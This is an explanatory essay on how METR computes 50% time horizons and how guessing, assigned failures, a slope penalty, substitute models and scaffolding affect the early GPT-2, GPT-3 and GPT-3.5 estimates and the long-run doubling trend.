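# How reliable are the time horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and what they do to the long-run trend

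## How a time horizon is computed and where the early values come from

The 50% time horizon of an AI model is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person takes to do the same task. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) applied it to twelve leading models released between 2019 and 2025, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months.

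The series starts with three OpenAI language models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, whose horizons are 2.4, 8.9 and 36.3 seconds. GPT-4, which followed GPT-3.5 by a year, has a horizon of about five minutes, and the trend now runs to many hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its running chart of the results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The first four years of the trend are therefore based on three values, all under a minute.

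The early models' seconds-long time horizons come from short questions that METR gave the models in a simple prompt. Runs in the software that METR uses for modern AI agents produced only zero and near-zero scores on longer tasks, and METR never ran GPT-2 in that software.

### From success rates to a horizon

METR first turns each model's successes and failures on a set of tasks into a single time horizon, then fits a line through the horizons over time. For most tasks, METR timed skilled people and took the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of their successful attempts as the human time t. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated t instead. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR set the pass mark at the level of human performance.

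For each model, METR then fits this curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task with human time t, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The fit has two unknowns, h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer, with a larger β giving a steeper fall.

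A small example with invented numbers shows how h emerges. Suppose a model attempts four tasks many times, with these results:

| Human time | Success rate | Log-odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 90% | +2.2 |
| 4 seconds | 75% | +1.1 |
| 16 seconds | 25% | −1.1 |
| 32 seconds | 10% | −2.2 |

Converting p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line in log t, β(log h − log t), which crosses zero at the horizon h. With base-2 logarithms, β is the amount the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. They fall by 1.1 from 2 to 4 seconds, which is one doubling, and by 2.2 from 4 to 16 seconds, which is two, so β is 1.1. At 4 seconds the log-odds are +1.1, so one more doubling brings them to zero, and h is 8 seconds.

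No task in the example takes 8 seconds. A horizon is a point on a fitted curve, so it can fall at a task length where nobody tested the model.

Real success rates do not fall so neatly on a line, so METR looks for the h and β that make the observed results most probable. METR (2026), in a post on its modelling assumptions, gives the quantity to maximise as the sum, over all tasks, of

w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

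where S is the model's observed success rate on the task and w is a weight. In the invented example, with equal weights, this sum is about −1.77 at h = 8 seconds. If h moves to 4 or to 16 seconds and β stays put, the sum drops to about −2.11. The fit therefore settles on 8.

METR weights the tasks so that near-duplicates don't dominate. It groups similar tasks into families and gives each task in a family of n tasks the weight 1/√n. Each task in a family of sixteen therefore counts a quarter as much as a task in a family of its own.

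In the same example, if we add a batch of ten-minute tasks and the model fails them all, h barely changes, because the curve with h = 8 seconds already predicts a success rate of about 0.1% on those tasks. For a very weak model, h depends on the pattern of success and failure on tasks a few seconds long.

METR took the shape of the curve from item response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams. Exam statisticians usually estimate a question's difficulty from the answers people give, but METR fixes a task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Each model's curve is therefore fitted independently, so later models' results cannot change GPT-2's horizon. Fixing difficulty this way also makes the horizon depend on human time, which METR itself calls "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model.

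Until March 2026, METR's code penalized large values of β, which made every fitted curve a little too shallow. According to METR, this mistake tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. The early values of 2.4, 8.9 and 36.3 seconds predate the correction, so this error, taken by itself, probably makes them somewhat too low. The size of the effect is hard to know because the model-by-model fits in METR's post begin with GPT-4.

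### From horizons to a doubling time

After estimating each model's horizon h, METR regresses log h on the model's release date, the day its developer first announced it. The regression uses ordinary least squares, which finds the straight line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. In base-2 logarithms, the slope is the number of doublings per unit of time, and the doubling time is one divided by the slope.

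Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one model has a horizon of 8 seconds and another, released two years later, has a horizon of 128 seconds. That is four doublings in 24 months, or a doubling time of six months. With a dozen models, the line will not pass through every point, so its slope is the one that best fits them all together. To put error bars on the slope, Kwa and colleagues repeated the whole calculation 10,000 times, each time resampling task families, tasks and attempts from their data.

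### Three suites of tasks

The tasks in METR's original version of March 2025 (TH1) come from three suites. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in 46 families, covering software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take people from about a minute to 30 hours. A short task can be looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia, while one 56-minute task is to work out conversion rules from examples and write a script that converts data files from one format to another. RE-Bench added seven machine learning research problems, each with a fixed rating of eight hours. The remaining 66 tasks, the Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), are single-step questions that take people between about 1 and 30 seconds.

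SWAA exists because of the early models. In exploratory work, Kwa and colleagues had used only HCAST and RE-Bench, on nine models from 2023 and 2024. Horizons were clearly growing, but only two of the models dated from 2023, the series covered about two years and five doublings, and the error bars were very wide. Leaving out the 2023 models cut the doubling time roughly in half, so the trend was too fragile to extrapolate years ahead.

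The remedy was to extend the series backwards. Older models, however, could do next to nothing on HCAST, whose shortest tasks take about a minute. METR therefore wrote shorter tasks, and brought the minimum human time down to under two seconds. The new questions fall into five families:

- **File selection:** which file has a certain property, or is the right one to read?
- **Alert triage:** which team in a company should look into an alert?
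- **Request routing:** what action does a request call for?
- **Code completion:** fill in a single missing word of code.
- **Math:** solve a simple sum, either bare or inside a small story about software.

The first three families are multiple choice and the other two are fill-in-the-blank. A sample file-selection question is which file most likely contains a password, with the choices credentials.txt, installation_notes.txt, main.py and launcher_win.exe.

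The question writers drafted 71 questions without running any model on them, then dropped five because more than one of the human testers got them wrong. They also developed the prompt on a separate set of practice questions. Keeping the writers blind to model results matters more than usual here because METR already had a trend from the later models when it built SWAA. Writers who could see GPT-2's answers might have tuned the questions, knowingly or not, until GPT-2 landed on that trend. Blinding rules this out, but the choice of questions was still not neutral in every respect, since METR aimed for lengths of roughly 2 to 15 seconds so that it could measure GPT-2 and GPT-3.

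In a post on the limits of the measure (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors concedes that SWAA is of lower quality than some easy benchmarks outside software, such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The same author calls the error bars without SWAA "super wide". METR preferred its own questions because they represent small steps that occur in real software work and within the longer tasks.

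The timing of SWAA matters because t enters the formula directly. METR's usual set-up for timing people adds an overhead of seconds to tens of seconds, which would make up much of the measured time on a two-second question. METR employees therefore answered the SWAA questions in a purpose-built web application, which timed them from the end of the general instructions until they chose a response. For HCAST, Kwa and colleagues reviewed recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Short HCAST tasks thus include an overhead that SWAA questions mostly lack. If anything, this lengthens the horizons of models slightly more capable than the early ones, such as GPT-4, relative to those of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

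In January 2026 METR released an enlarged suite, TH1.1, with 228 tasks. The growth came from HCAST, and SWAA stayed at 66 questions. METR (2026) reports new estimates for 14 models, but not for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, because running them again would have required significant changes to the agent software. METR carried their TH1 values over into the new long-run trend, so the early part of that trend is still based on the original suite.

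### The early scores

METR gave the models SWAA questions in a simple prompt with a few worked examples. HCAST and RE-Bench tasks require a model to open files, run programs and react to what happens, so METR used a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, passes on its commands and returns the results. In the basic scaffold, the model issues one Python or Bash command at a time, sees the output, and continues until it submits an answer or uses up its budget.

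The table gives the results, with the first version of GPT-4 for comparison. The success rates come from Kwa and colleagues. The dates and horizons are METR's TH1 values as first released, taken from the copy on the web page *AI Doubling Rate*.

| Model | Date in METR's series | 50% time horizon | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 2.4 seconds | 0.40 | none | none |
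| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | 28 May 2020 | 8.9 seconds | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct) | 15 March 2022 | 36.3 seconds | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 (0314) | 14 March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

GPT-2 could not run in the scaffold, so it has no scores on the longer tasks, and METR entered zeros for it in the fit. The names in brackets for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are the substitute models METR ran because OpenAI had withdrawn the originals.

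GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 score one percentage point apart on HCAST and thirty points apart on SWAA. HCAST is too hard to tell them apart. Testers call this a floor effect, a loss of information that occurs when a test is so hard that weak models all score at or near the minimum. If a model fails every task, the likelihood keeps improving as the horizon h shrinks, so the fit has no best value and shows only that the horizon is well below the length of the shortest tasks. GPT-3 scores zero on HCAST, so its horizon could be 30 seconds or a tenth of a second based on those tasks alone. Both models score above the minimum on SWAA.

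SWAA can barely distinguish between the later models, because GPT-4 answers 98% of the questions correctly and several of its successors answer all of them. Whether a model's horizon is five minutes or five hours must therefore depend on HCAST and RE-Bench. METR confirms this by finding that dropping the SWAA questions altogether shifts its time horizon results by less than 10%. In practice, the early part of the trend comes from SWAA and the rest from tests in a different format.

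Whether the early values are accurate is a separate question from how much an error in them would change the slope of the fitted line. GPT-2's value, for example, is accurate if the model can complete half of the software tasks that take a person 2.4 seconds. If every horizon in the series were too long by the same factor, each value would be wrong but the doubling time would still be exactly right.

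Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in the horizon of any one model. Tasks of the same human length differ in how hard they are for models, they argue, so an unusually easy sample of tasks raises all the horizons together. This argument works well for models tested on the same tasks, but less well for comparing early models, whose horizons depend mainly on SWAA, with later ones, whose horizons depend mainly on HCAST. If the SWAA questions happen to be easy for language models, the early horizons rise and the later ones hardly move, which flattens the trend line and makes the estimated doubling time too long. If the questions happen to be hard, the estimate is too short.

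METR says the slope of the long-run trend is "pretty similar" whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. That sixfold range is about two and a half doublings, compared with roughly eleven doublings between GPT-2 and o3, OpenAI's model of April 2025. But GPT-2 is at the start of the series, where a misplaced point affects the slope of a fitted line most.

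## GPT-2: guessing, and zeros that were assigned rather than measured

GPT-2's 2.4-second horizon depends on a single measured score, its 40% on SWAA. The rest of the fit consists of 104 longer tasks that METR marked as failures without running the model. METR's formula also doesn't account for lucky guesses, which matter much more at a score of 40% than at 98%.

### How 40% becomes about two seconds

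If a model gets fewer than half of the questions right, and does worse on longer ones, its horizon has to be shorter than a typical question. METR aimed for SWAA questions that take people between 2 and 15 seconds, and the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 5.5 seconds. Suppose, to keep things simple, that GPT-2 answers 40% of 5.5-second questions correctly. The log-odds of 40% are log(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, and METR's formula gives

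β(log h − log 5.5) = −0.41, so h = 5.5 × e^(−0.41/β)

Logarithms here and below are natural. To get h, we still need the slope β. METR faced the same problem in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) with public benchmarks that report only an overall percentage, which cannot determine both h and β. METR therefore set β to its average value on the original task suite, which is roughly 0.6 for base-2 logarithms, or about 0.87 for natural ones.

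Setting β to 0.87 gives GPT-2 a horizon of 3.4 seconds, and setting it to 0.5 gives 2.4 seconds, the published value. This calculation is too rough to recover GPT-2's actual slope, but it shows how a score of 40% leads to a horizon of a few seconds and how much the horizon depends on β.

The slopes that METR estimates separately for each model may be unreliable. In its 2026 post on modelling assumptions, METR left out each family of tasks in turn, refitted the curves, and checked how well they predicted the missing results. The version in which all models share one slope predicted them best. The models in that test start with GPT-4, but the problem is probably at least as large for GPT-2, whose only measured results are on 66 short questions. A shared slope near the average would put GPT-2's horizon closer to 3.4 seconds than to 2.4.

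### Right answers by chance

One SWAA question, which takes people about three seconds, asks which of four files is a shell script: run.sh, run.txt, run.py or run.md. A model that picks at random will be right a quarter of the time. When METR timed people, it allowed them only one selection on each multiple-choice question, to prevent random guessing (Kwa et al.). The formula for models has no equivalent safeguard. In the formula, success falls towards zero as questions get longer, but a model guessing among four options will still be right 25% of the time.

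Exam statisticians handle this with a third parameter, the guessing rate c:

p = c + (1 − c)σ(β(log h − log t))

We can read this as a model that solves a question with probability σ(...) and otherwise guesses, with a chance c of being right. METR's formula is the special case where c is zero. In the three-parameter version, h is the length at which the model solves half of the questions without guessing. With four options, its success rate at that length is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%, because it has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the remaining questions correctly.

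The observed success rate therefore reaches 50% only on longer questions. To find out how much longer, set c to 0.25 and p to 0.5:

0.25 + 0.75σ(x) = 0.5, so σ(x) = 1/3

Here x stands for β(log h − log t). A probability of one third means odds of 1 to 2, so x is −log 2. This gives

β(log h − log t) = −log 2

log t = log h + (log 2)/β

t = h × 2^(1/β)

Guessing inflates the horizon more when the slope is shallow, because task length has to increase more for the success rate to fall from 62.5% to 50%. If h is the length at which the model knows half of the answers, the observed 50% point is twice h when β is 1 and four times h when β is 0.5. If we take 2.4 seconds as GPT-2's observed 50% point, h is 1.2 seconds when β is 1, 1.1 seconds when β is 0.87, and 0.6 seconds when β is 0.5.

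The β in this correction is the slope without guessing, and it is steeper than the slope METR's formula would find in the same data. Guessing raises the success rate on long questions, which flattens the observed curve. At the 50% point, the observed curve is a third less steep than it would be without guessing. If METR's fit gave GPT-2 a slope of 0.5, the correction would need a slope of about 0.75, and the horizon without guessing would be just under one second.

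This assumes that every question has four options, which overstates the problem, because a model that has to fill in a missing word of code or the answer to a sum has almost no chance of guessing correctly. Suppose a share m of the questions are multiple choice and both kinds are equally hard for GPT-2. The overall guessing rate is then m/4, and the observed 50% point is h × (1/(1 − m/2))^(1/β).

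The number of human attempts gives a rough estimate of m. Kwa and colleagues had people attempt each multiple-choice question four times and each fill-in question three times, and they report 249 SWAA attempts in total. If those attempts cover the 66 final questions, 51 of the questions were multiple choice. If they cover all 71 drafts, 36 were. With β at 0.87, guessing then lengthens GPT-2's horizon by a factor of 1.8 (for 51 questions) or 1.4 (for 36), compared with 2.2 when every question has four options. Without guessing, the horizon would be 1.4 or 1.7 seconds, respectively. Even these corrections are too large if GPT-2 sometimes replied with something other than one of the four options, since its chance of guessing correctly was then below 25%.

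Kwa and colleagues at METR acknowledge the missing parameter in a footnote. They write that leaving it out changes only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and "does not meaningfully affect our results". Guessing inflates the scores of better models less. Every question has four options, so a score s corresponds to knowing (s − 0.25)/0.75 of the answers. Correcting for guessing lowers GPT-2's score from 40% to 20% and GPT-3's from 65% to 53%, but GPT-3.5's only from 95% to 93%.

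Guessing therefore makes the first two horizons in the series too long, and correcting for it would make the trend steeper. METR's claim about its overall results is still plausible, because the more realistic corrections, to 1.4 or 1.7 seconds, shorten GPT-2's horizon by less than one doubling, and there are roughly eleven doublings between GPT-2 and o3.

One could also argue that guessing needs no correction. The horizon depends on how often a model completes tasks, and a task completed by luck is still completed. If a job involves picking the right file out of four, a program that picks at random will be right a quarter of the time, and that is part of its actual performance. On this definition, lucky guesses should count as successes, though METR's formula may still fit the data badly.

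The problem with this defence is that the test supplies the four options. A programmer looking for a password in a real project may have hundreds of files to choose from, and a random pick is almost never right. Guessing also contributes next to nothing on HCAST, where the model has to complete tasks such as fixing a bug or writing a script. A horizon that includes guesses therefore measures something different for GPT-2 than for GPT-4. Because the trend line compares the two, the value without guessing is the better one to use.

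### Failures that nobody observed

METR never ran GPT-2 on HCAST or RE-Bench because the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, is too short. It holds 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and METR's scaffold would have to fit the task, the instructions for using the tools and a growing record of commands and results into that space.

Kwa and colleagues gave GPT-2 a score of zero on all of these tasks because GPT-3, which is far more capable, scores zero on them too. This inference is sensible, even though GPT-3's zeros partly reflect its trouble with the scaffold's command format, because a model that often fails to pick the right file out of four will not be able to debug a molecular dynamics simulation. They say that removing the assigned zeros has "a negligible effect" on all the later results in their paper.

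That is surprising at first, because the zeros make up most of the data in GPT-2's fit. METR's weighting gives a family of n tasks a total weight of √n. SWAA's five families have a combined weight of at most 18, which is the total if they are all the same size. HCAST has 97 tasks in 46 families, so its weight is at least 52. The failures that METR assigned therefore count for at least about three times as much as the answers that GPT-2 gave.

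But a task's effect on a logistic fit depends on its weight multiplied by the gap between the observed result and the predicted one. If the curve already gives tasks a 0.2% chance of success, failures on them barely change the fit, however many there are.

The gap depends on the slope. With a horizon of 2.4 seconds and β at 0.87, the predicted success rate is 6% on a one-minute task, 2% on a four-minute task and 0.2% on a one-hour task. Most HCAST tasks take longer than four minutes, so the zeros would have little effect. With β at 0.5, the same predictions are 17%, 9% and 2.5%. A long run of failures is then hard to reconcile with the curve, and the fit has to change.

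The next table gives the horizons for three invented cases, calculated with METR's formula without any penalty on the slope. Each model answers questions that take people 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, all with equal weight. The last column adds failures on tasks of about 4 minutes, 17 minutes, 68 minutes and 4.5 hours, with three times the total weight of the short questions.

| Invented model | Success at 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds | Horizon from short questions only | Horizon with zeros added |
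|---|---|---|---|
| Steep decline | 65%, 45%, 30%, 20% | 3.5 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Gentle decline | 50%, 45%, 35%, 30% | 2.1 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Pure guessing | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | none | 1.0 second |

The first two models both average 40%, like GPT-2. Adding the zeros barely changes the horizon when success declines steeply, but lengthens it by half when success declines gently.

Although the assigned zeros count as failures, they probably lengthen GPT-2's horizon, if they distort it at all. They make the fitted curve drop faster, but the short questions still keep it near 40% at around 5 or 6 seconds. A steeper curve through that point rises faster toward shorter tasks, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length than a shallower one would.

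The guesser in the last row knows nothing and gets 25% of the short questions right at every length. Its success rate never crosses 50%, so those questions alone give it no horizon. Once we add the zeros, METR's formula fits a curve from 25% at a few seconds to 0% at a few minutes, and that curve crosses 50% at about one second. This horizon reflects the change from a test where guessing works to one where it doesn't. A published horizon of about one second would therefore be weak evidence that a model has any ability at all.

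METR later adopted a rule that would catch some cases of this kind. When it extended the method to other benchmarks, it left a benchmark out of the main analysis if more than half of the models had a β below 0.25 in base-2 logarithms, because human time then predicts success too weakly for a horizon to mean much. On the short questions alone, the guesser has a β of zero, and the gentle decline in the table has a β of about 0.3, slightly above the cut-off.

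METR is very likely right that the zeros have a negligible effect on the trend. Even in the gentle case, the shift from 2.1 to 3.2 seconds is only about 0.6 of a doubling. GPT-2's own horizon is less secure, because multiple-choice questions produce the kind of gentle decline that makes the zeros matter, and a change of half a doubling is large for a value based on so little evidence.

A better fit would set c to 0.25 on multiple-choice questions and to zero on everything else. The curve could then fit both lucky answers on SWAA and complete failure on HCAST without being distorted. METR's running chart links to its raw data and analysis code, so other researchers can try this.

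### The penalty on steep curves

The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 pushed in the opposite direction. METR's code had maximised

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. The log-likelihood is the sum that measures how well a curve fits the results. Subtracting β² puts a price on steepness, so the code settled for a slightly worse fit with a shallower slope. METR fixed this by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

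The rough calculation for GPT-2 shows why a shallower slope shortens a weak model's horizon. GPT-2's success rate is already below 50% in the middle of the SWAA range, so its 50% point lies at shorter tasks, and a flatter curve moves that point to even shorter ones. Lowering β from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces the horizon from 2.8 seconds to 2.4. For strong models, a flatter curve makes the horizon longer, because they succeed on most tasks and their 50% point lies at the long end of the range.

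METR gives no figure for how much the penalty lowered GPT-2's value. Correcting the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. For illustration, a 20% increase would take GPT-2 from 2.4 to 2.9 seconds, about a quarter of a doubling. Correcting for guessing would lower the value by more than that under every assumption used above, so the published value is probably too long as a measure of what GPT-2 could do without guessing.

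METR does not appear to have published a corrected value for GPT-2. It reused the model's old estimate alongside the enlarged task suite in January 2026, five weeks before the correction. The update log on METR's chart has an entry for 3 March 2026 about the mistake, but it doesn't mention GPT-2 or list new values for any of the early models.

METR could correct the penalty without running GPT-2 again by refitting the curve to the answers it already has, so the difficulty with the scaffold is no obstacle. METR may have done this and changed the number in its data without announcing it. But the 2.4 seconds in *AI Doubling Rate* comes from a list that ends with models from November 2025, and it matches the two seconds in Kwa and colleagues' paper. It is almost certainly the original estimate, with the penalty still in it.

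## GPT-3: a substitute model in an agent scaffold it could not use

The second point in METR's series has GPT-3's release date, but its horizon of 8.9 seconds comes from davinci-002, which OpenAI released more than three years later. METR ran davinci-002 on the longer tasks, so its zeros there are real results, unlike GPT-2's. But they are poor evidence of what the model could do, because it could not follow the command format of METR's scaffold.

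The substitution probably makes the 8.9-second time horizon too long. The scaffold probably makes it too short, but by less, because the estimate depends mainly on the SWAA questions, which davinci-002 answered using a simple prompt.

### The model behind the date

GPT-3 was a family of models of different sizes, and the name usually refers to the largest, davinci. Outside users could reach it only through OpenAI's paid API. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI announced in July 2023 that davinci would stop working on 4 January 2024 and that requests for it would go to davinci-002 instead. When METR published its first horizons in March 2025, the original davinci had been unavailable for over a year.

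Kwa and colleagues explain in a footnote that they ran the closest models still available, "which OpenAI advertises as having equivalent performance", and gave them the release dates of the originals. In July 2023 OpenAI called davinci-002 a replacement and described the automatic switch to it as an upgrade. *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, the OpenAI announcement that made the new model available, also uses the word "replacements". Neither announcement compares the new model's performance with the old one's. OpenAI may have claimed equivalence elsewhere, but a company that moves its customers to a new model has good reason to make it at least as good as the old one, with no need to match its performance exactly.

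LLM Reference's *davinci*, an entry in a third-party catalogue of models, dates the release of davinci-002 to 22 August 2023. The entry mixes up details of davinci and davinci-002, but its date fits between OpenAI's July announcement and the January shutdown. If that date is right, davinci-002 came out 39 months after the date at which METR's series places it. Its training data are also too recent for GPT-3. OpenAI's *davinci-002*, the model's page for developers, lists a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, fifteen months after GPT-3 came out.

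Published test results also suggest that davinci-002 is the stronger model. On *MERA* (2024), a collection of language-model tests in Russian, it scored 38.3 overall, close to Mistral's 40.0 and above the 36.8 and 32.7 of two versions of Llama 2. Those models are all from 2023. On the Russian version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, *MERA* reports 61% for davinci-002. *GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 34% for the original davinci on the English version, where guessing gives 25%. The two tests use different questions and prompts, so the exact size of the gap means little, but these differences are unlikely to explain all of it.

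OpenAI also offered davinci-002 as the replacement for curie, a smaller GPT-3 model, and *MERA* lists no parameter count for it. So davinci-002 may be smaller than davinci and trained on newer text, and it may be worse at some things.

METR also used a substitute for GPT-3.5, but the evidence there is much better. The series uses 15 March 2022, the date of code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002, but METR ran gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Zheng and colleagues tested all three models under the same conditions. The results below cover TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions), HumanEval (writing a short Python function from a description) and MBPP (basic Python problems). The models got one worked example for TriviaQA, none for HumanEval and three for MBPP.

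| Model | Role in METR's series | TriviaQA | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | original GPT-3, not run | 61.5% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| code-davinci-002 | original GPT-3.5, not run | 82.6% | 24.2% | 67.3% |
| text-davinci-002 | original GPT-3.5, not run | 78.6% | 29.3% | 70.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | run as GPT-3.5 | 87.2% | 61.2% | 80.4% |
| gpt-4-0314 | GPT-4 | 92.3% | 66.3% | 85.5% |

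The GPT-3.5 substitute, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, solves more than twice as many HumanEval problems as either of the models whose date it was given. OpenAI wrote that it trained the substitute "similarly to text-davinci-003", a successor to text-davinci-002 that scored 57.6% on HumanEval in the same tests. METR's GPT-3.5 is therefore closer to OpenAI's models of late 2022 than to those of March 2022.

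A substitute that is too strong for its date raises the early end of the trend line, which flattens the line and makes the doubling time too long. Moving davinci-002 to its true date, August 2023, would not fix this, because METR fits its trend to the leading models of each period and GPT-4 was already out by then. A fix would require the original GPT-3's score on SWAA, which is missing.

Suppose the original GPT-3 would have scored 55% instead of davinci-002's 65%. The log-odds would fall from 0.62 to 0.20, and with the slope β at METR's average of 0.87, the horizon would shrink by a factor of e^(0.42/0.87), or 1.6. GPT-3's horizon would then be about 5.5 seconds instead of 8.9, a difference of 0.7 doublings. The original GPT-3 was clearly better than GPT-2, so its horizon should fall between GPT-2's published 2.4 seconds and davinci-002's, before any correction for guessing. Those two horizons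 are only 1.9 doublings apart, which roughly limits the error.

### One command at a time

For the longer tasks, METR ran davinci-002 in a basic scaffold called modular-public, which works in a loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task, a description of the tools and the record of the run so far, which it trims if necessary to fit the context window.
2. The model may write out some reasoning, and then has to give one command in a fixed format. For davinci-002, this was the name of a tool inside a tag with angle brackets, followed by the tool's input and a closing tag.
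3. If the scaffold finds a command in that format, it runs it and adds the output, including any error messages, to the record.
4. If it finds none, it adds a reminder of the format.
5. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or uses up its budget.

Kwa and colleagues published an excerpt from one of davinci-002's runs. In it, the scaffold reminds the model that its last message contained no command and gives the correct format. The model replies with five lines, each with the name of a tool (bash, python or submit), a single angle bracket and a command. The commands create an empty text file, load Python's time module, wait ten seconds, close Python and submit "python main.py" as the answer.

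A more tolerant scaffold could have accepted these lines, since the tools exist and the meaning of each line is clear enough, but the run would probably still have failed. Kwa and colleagues also show GPT-4o on the same task, writing a Python script that reads a particular line from a file. None of davinci-002's commands would help write such a script. In this excerpt, davinci-002 therefore used the wrong format and also made no progress on the task, but one excerpt is not enough to tell how often each failure occurred.

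The format failure is what one would expect from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. OpenAI describes its GPT base models as "not trained with instruction following" and marks function calling as unsupported for davinci-002. When the scaffold sends a reminder, the model treats it as part of a document and produces a plausible continuation. That could be a correct command, but it could also be a log of somebody's terminal session, which is roughly what the five lines look like. Developers train later models on many examples of requests followed by suitable responses, so a reminder usually works.

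The loop can also make the problem worse, because each badly formatted message goes into the record and base models tend to continue the patterns in it. After several failures in a row, the model is likely to produce another.

A base model can therefore lose marks on things it knows. For example, Zheng and colleagues report scores for the base model code-davinci-002 and for text-davinci-002, a version of it that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions. On RACE-h, a set of multiple-choice reading questions, the base model scored 82.3% and the tuned one 80.5%. On DROP, where a model has to write a short answer about a passage, the base model scored 10.7 and the tuned one 47.7, although both had three worked examples. Zheng and colleagues do not explain this gap, but DROP's scoring compares the words in the reply with those in the correct answer, so a base model that gives the right answer and then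 keeps writing would lose most of its marks.

### What a fairer test would look like

The simplest improvement would be for METR to replace the prompt's description of the command format with one or two complete runs, including correct commands, their outputs and a submitted answer. Davinci-002 could then produce the correct format by continuing the pattern. Zheng and colleagues found that a single worked example was enough for the stronger base models to follow the format of multiple-choice questions. METR's SWAA prompt also contains a few worked examples, and davinci-002 scored 65% with it. The runs would fit in davinci-002's context window of 16,384 tokens, though even one might not have fitted in the original GPT-3's window of about 2,000.

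METR could also drop the loop for some tasks and score a single completion. For a bug-fixing task, METR would give the model the faulty file and the start of a corrected version, then run the finished file against the task's checks, much as HumanEval does. This method only works when everything the model needs fits in the prompt. It also makes the task easier than the one METR timed people on, because those people had to find the faulty file themselves.

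For questions with fixed options, a tester can take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability instead of asking for a written answer. The model then cannot fail by writing in the wrong format. Zheng and colleagues decided against this, partly because they think following instructions is an important ability that a test should count.

That is the best argument for keeping METR's zeros. A time horizon is meant to describe what an AI agent can get done, and a model that cannot give a valid command gets nothing done. The argument would be decisive if METR had measured every model in the scaffold. But davinci-002's horizon of 8.9 seconds comes from SWAA, where worked examples helped it answer in the right format. METR gave the model this help on tasks of a few seconds but not on tasks of a minute or more.

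### Unequal effort

Elicitation is testers' term for the work of getting a model to show what it can do, including writing prompts, choosing tools and adapting the scaffold. Kwa and colleagues write that it can make "a very large difference" to performance, and that they did only a limited amount. They spent two to three engineer-weeks on each of two models, o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran all the other models in existing scaffolds with minor changes at most.

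Both o1 and davinci-002 had trouble with tools, but METR did more to help o1. It gave o1 a different scaffold called triframe. At each step, the model writes a plan, proposes three commands that follow it and three that ignore it, and rates all six twice. The scaffold then runs the command with the highest average rating. davinci-002 got the basic scaffold and a reminder. METR's priorities make sense, since people want to know what the newest models can do. But putting more effort into newer models tends to make a trend steeper, because it raises the later values and not the early ones.

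METR has some evidence of how much the surrounding software matters for newer models. For its enlarged suite of January 2026, it moved from Vivaria, its own testing platform, to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute. It then compared five models on the original tasks on both platforms. The last column of the table below gives the difference in doublings.

| Model | Horizon on Vivaria | Horizon on Inspect | Change in doublings |
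|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −0.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +0.1 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −0.1 |

GPT-4o's horizon fell by about a third on identical tasks. The horizons have wide confidence intervals, and GPT-4o's two overlap, but most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which was the same on both platforms. METR therefore compared the scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, and METR concluded that both were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. The other three models showed no significant difference. On the enlarged suite, the gap between GPT-4o's two horizons narrowed to six minutes versus five.

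All five models had been trained to follow instructions and use tools. Changing the platform moved their horizons by at most 0.6 doublings, and not in a consistent direction. Changing the scaffold could matter far more for davinci-002, which often failed to produce a valid command, but METR has published no comparison for it.

### Would GPT-3 have failed anyway?

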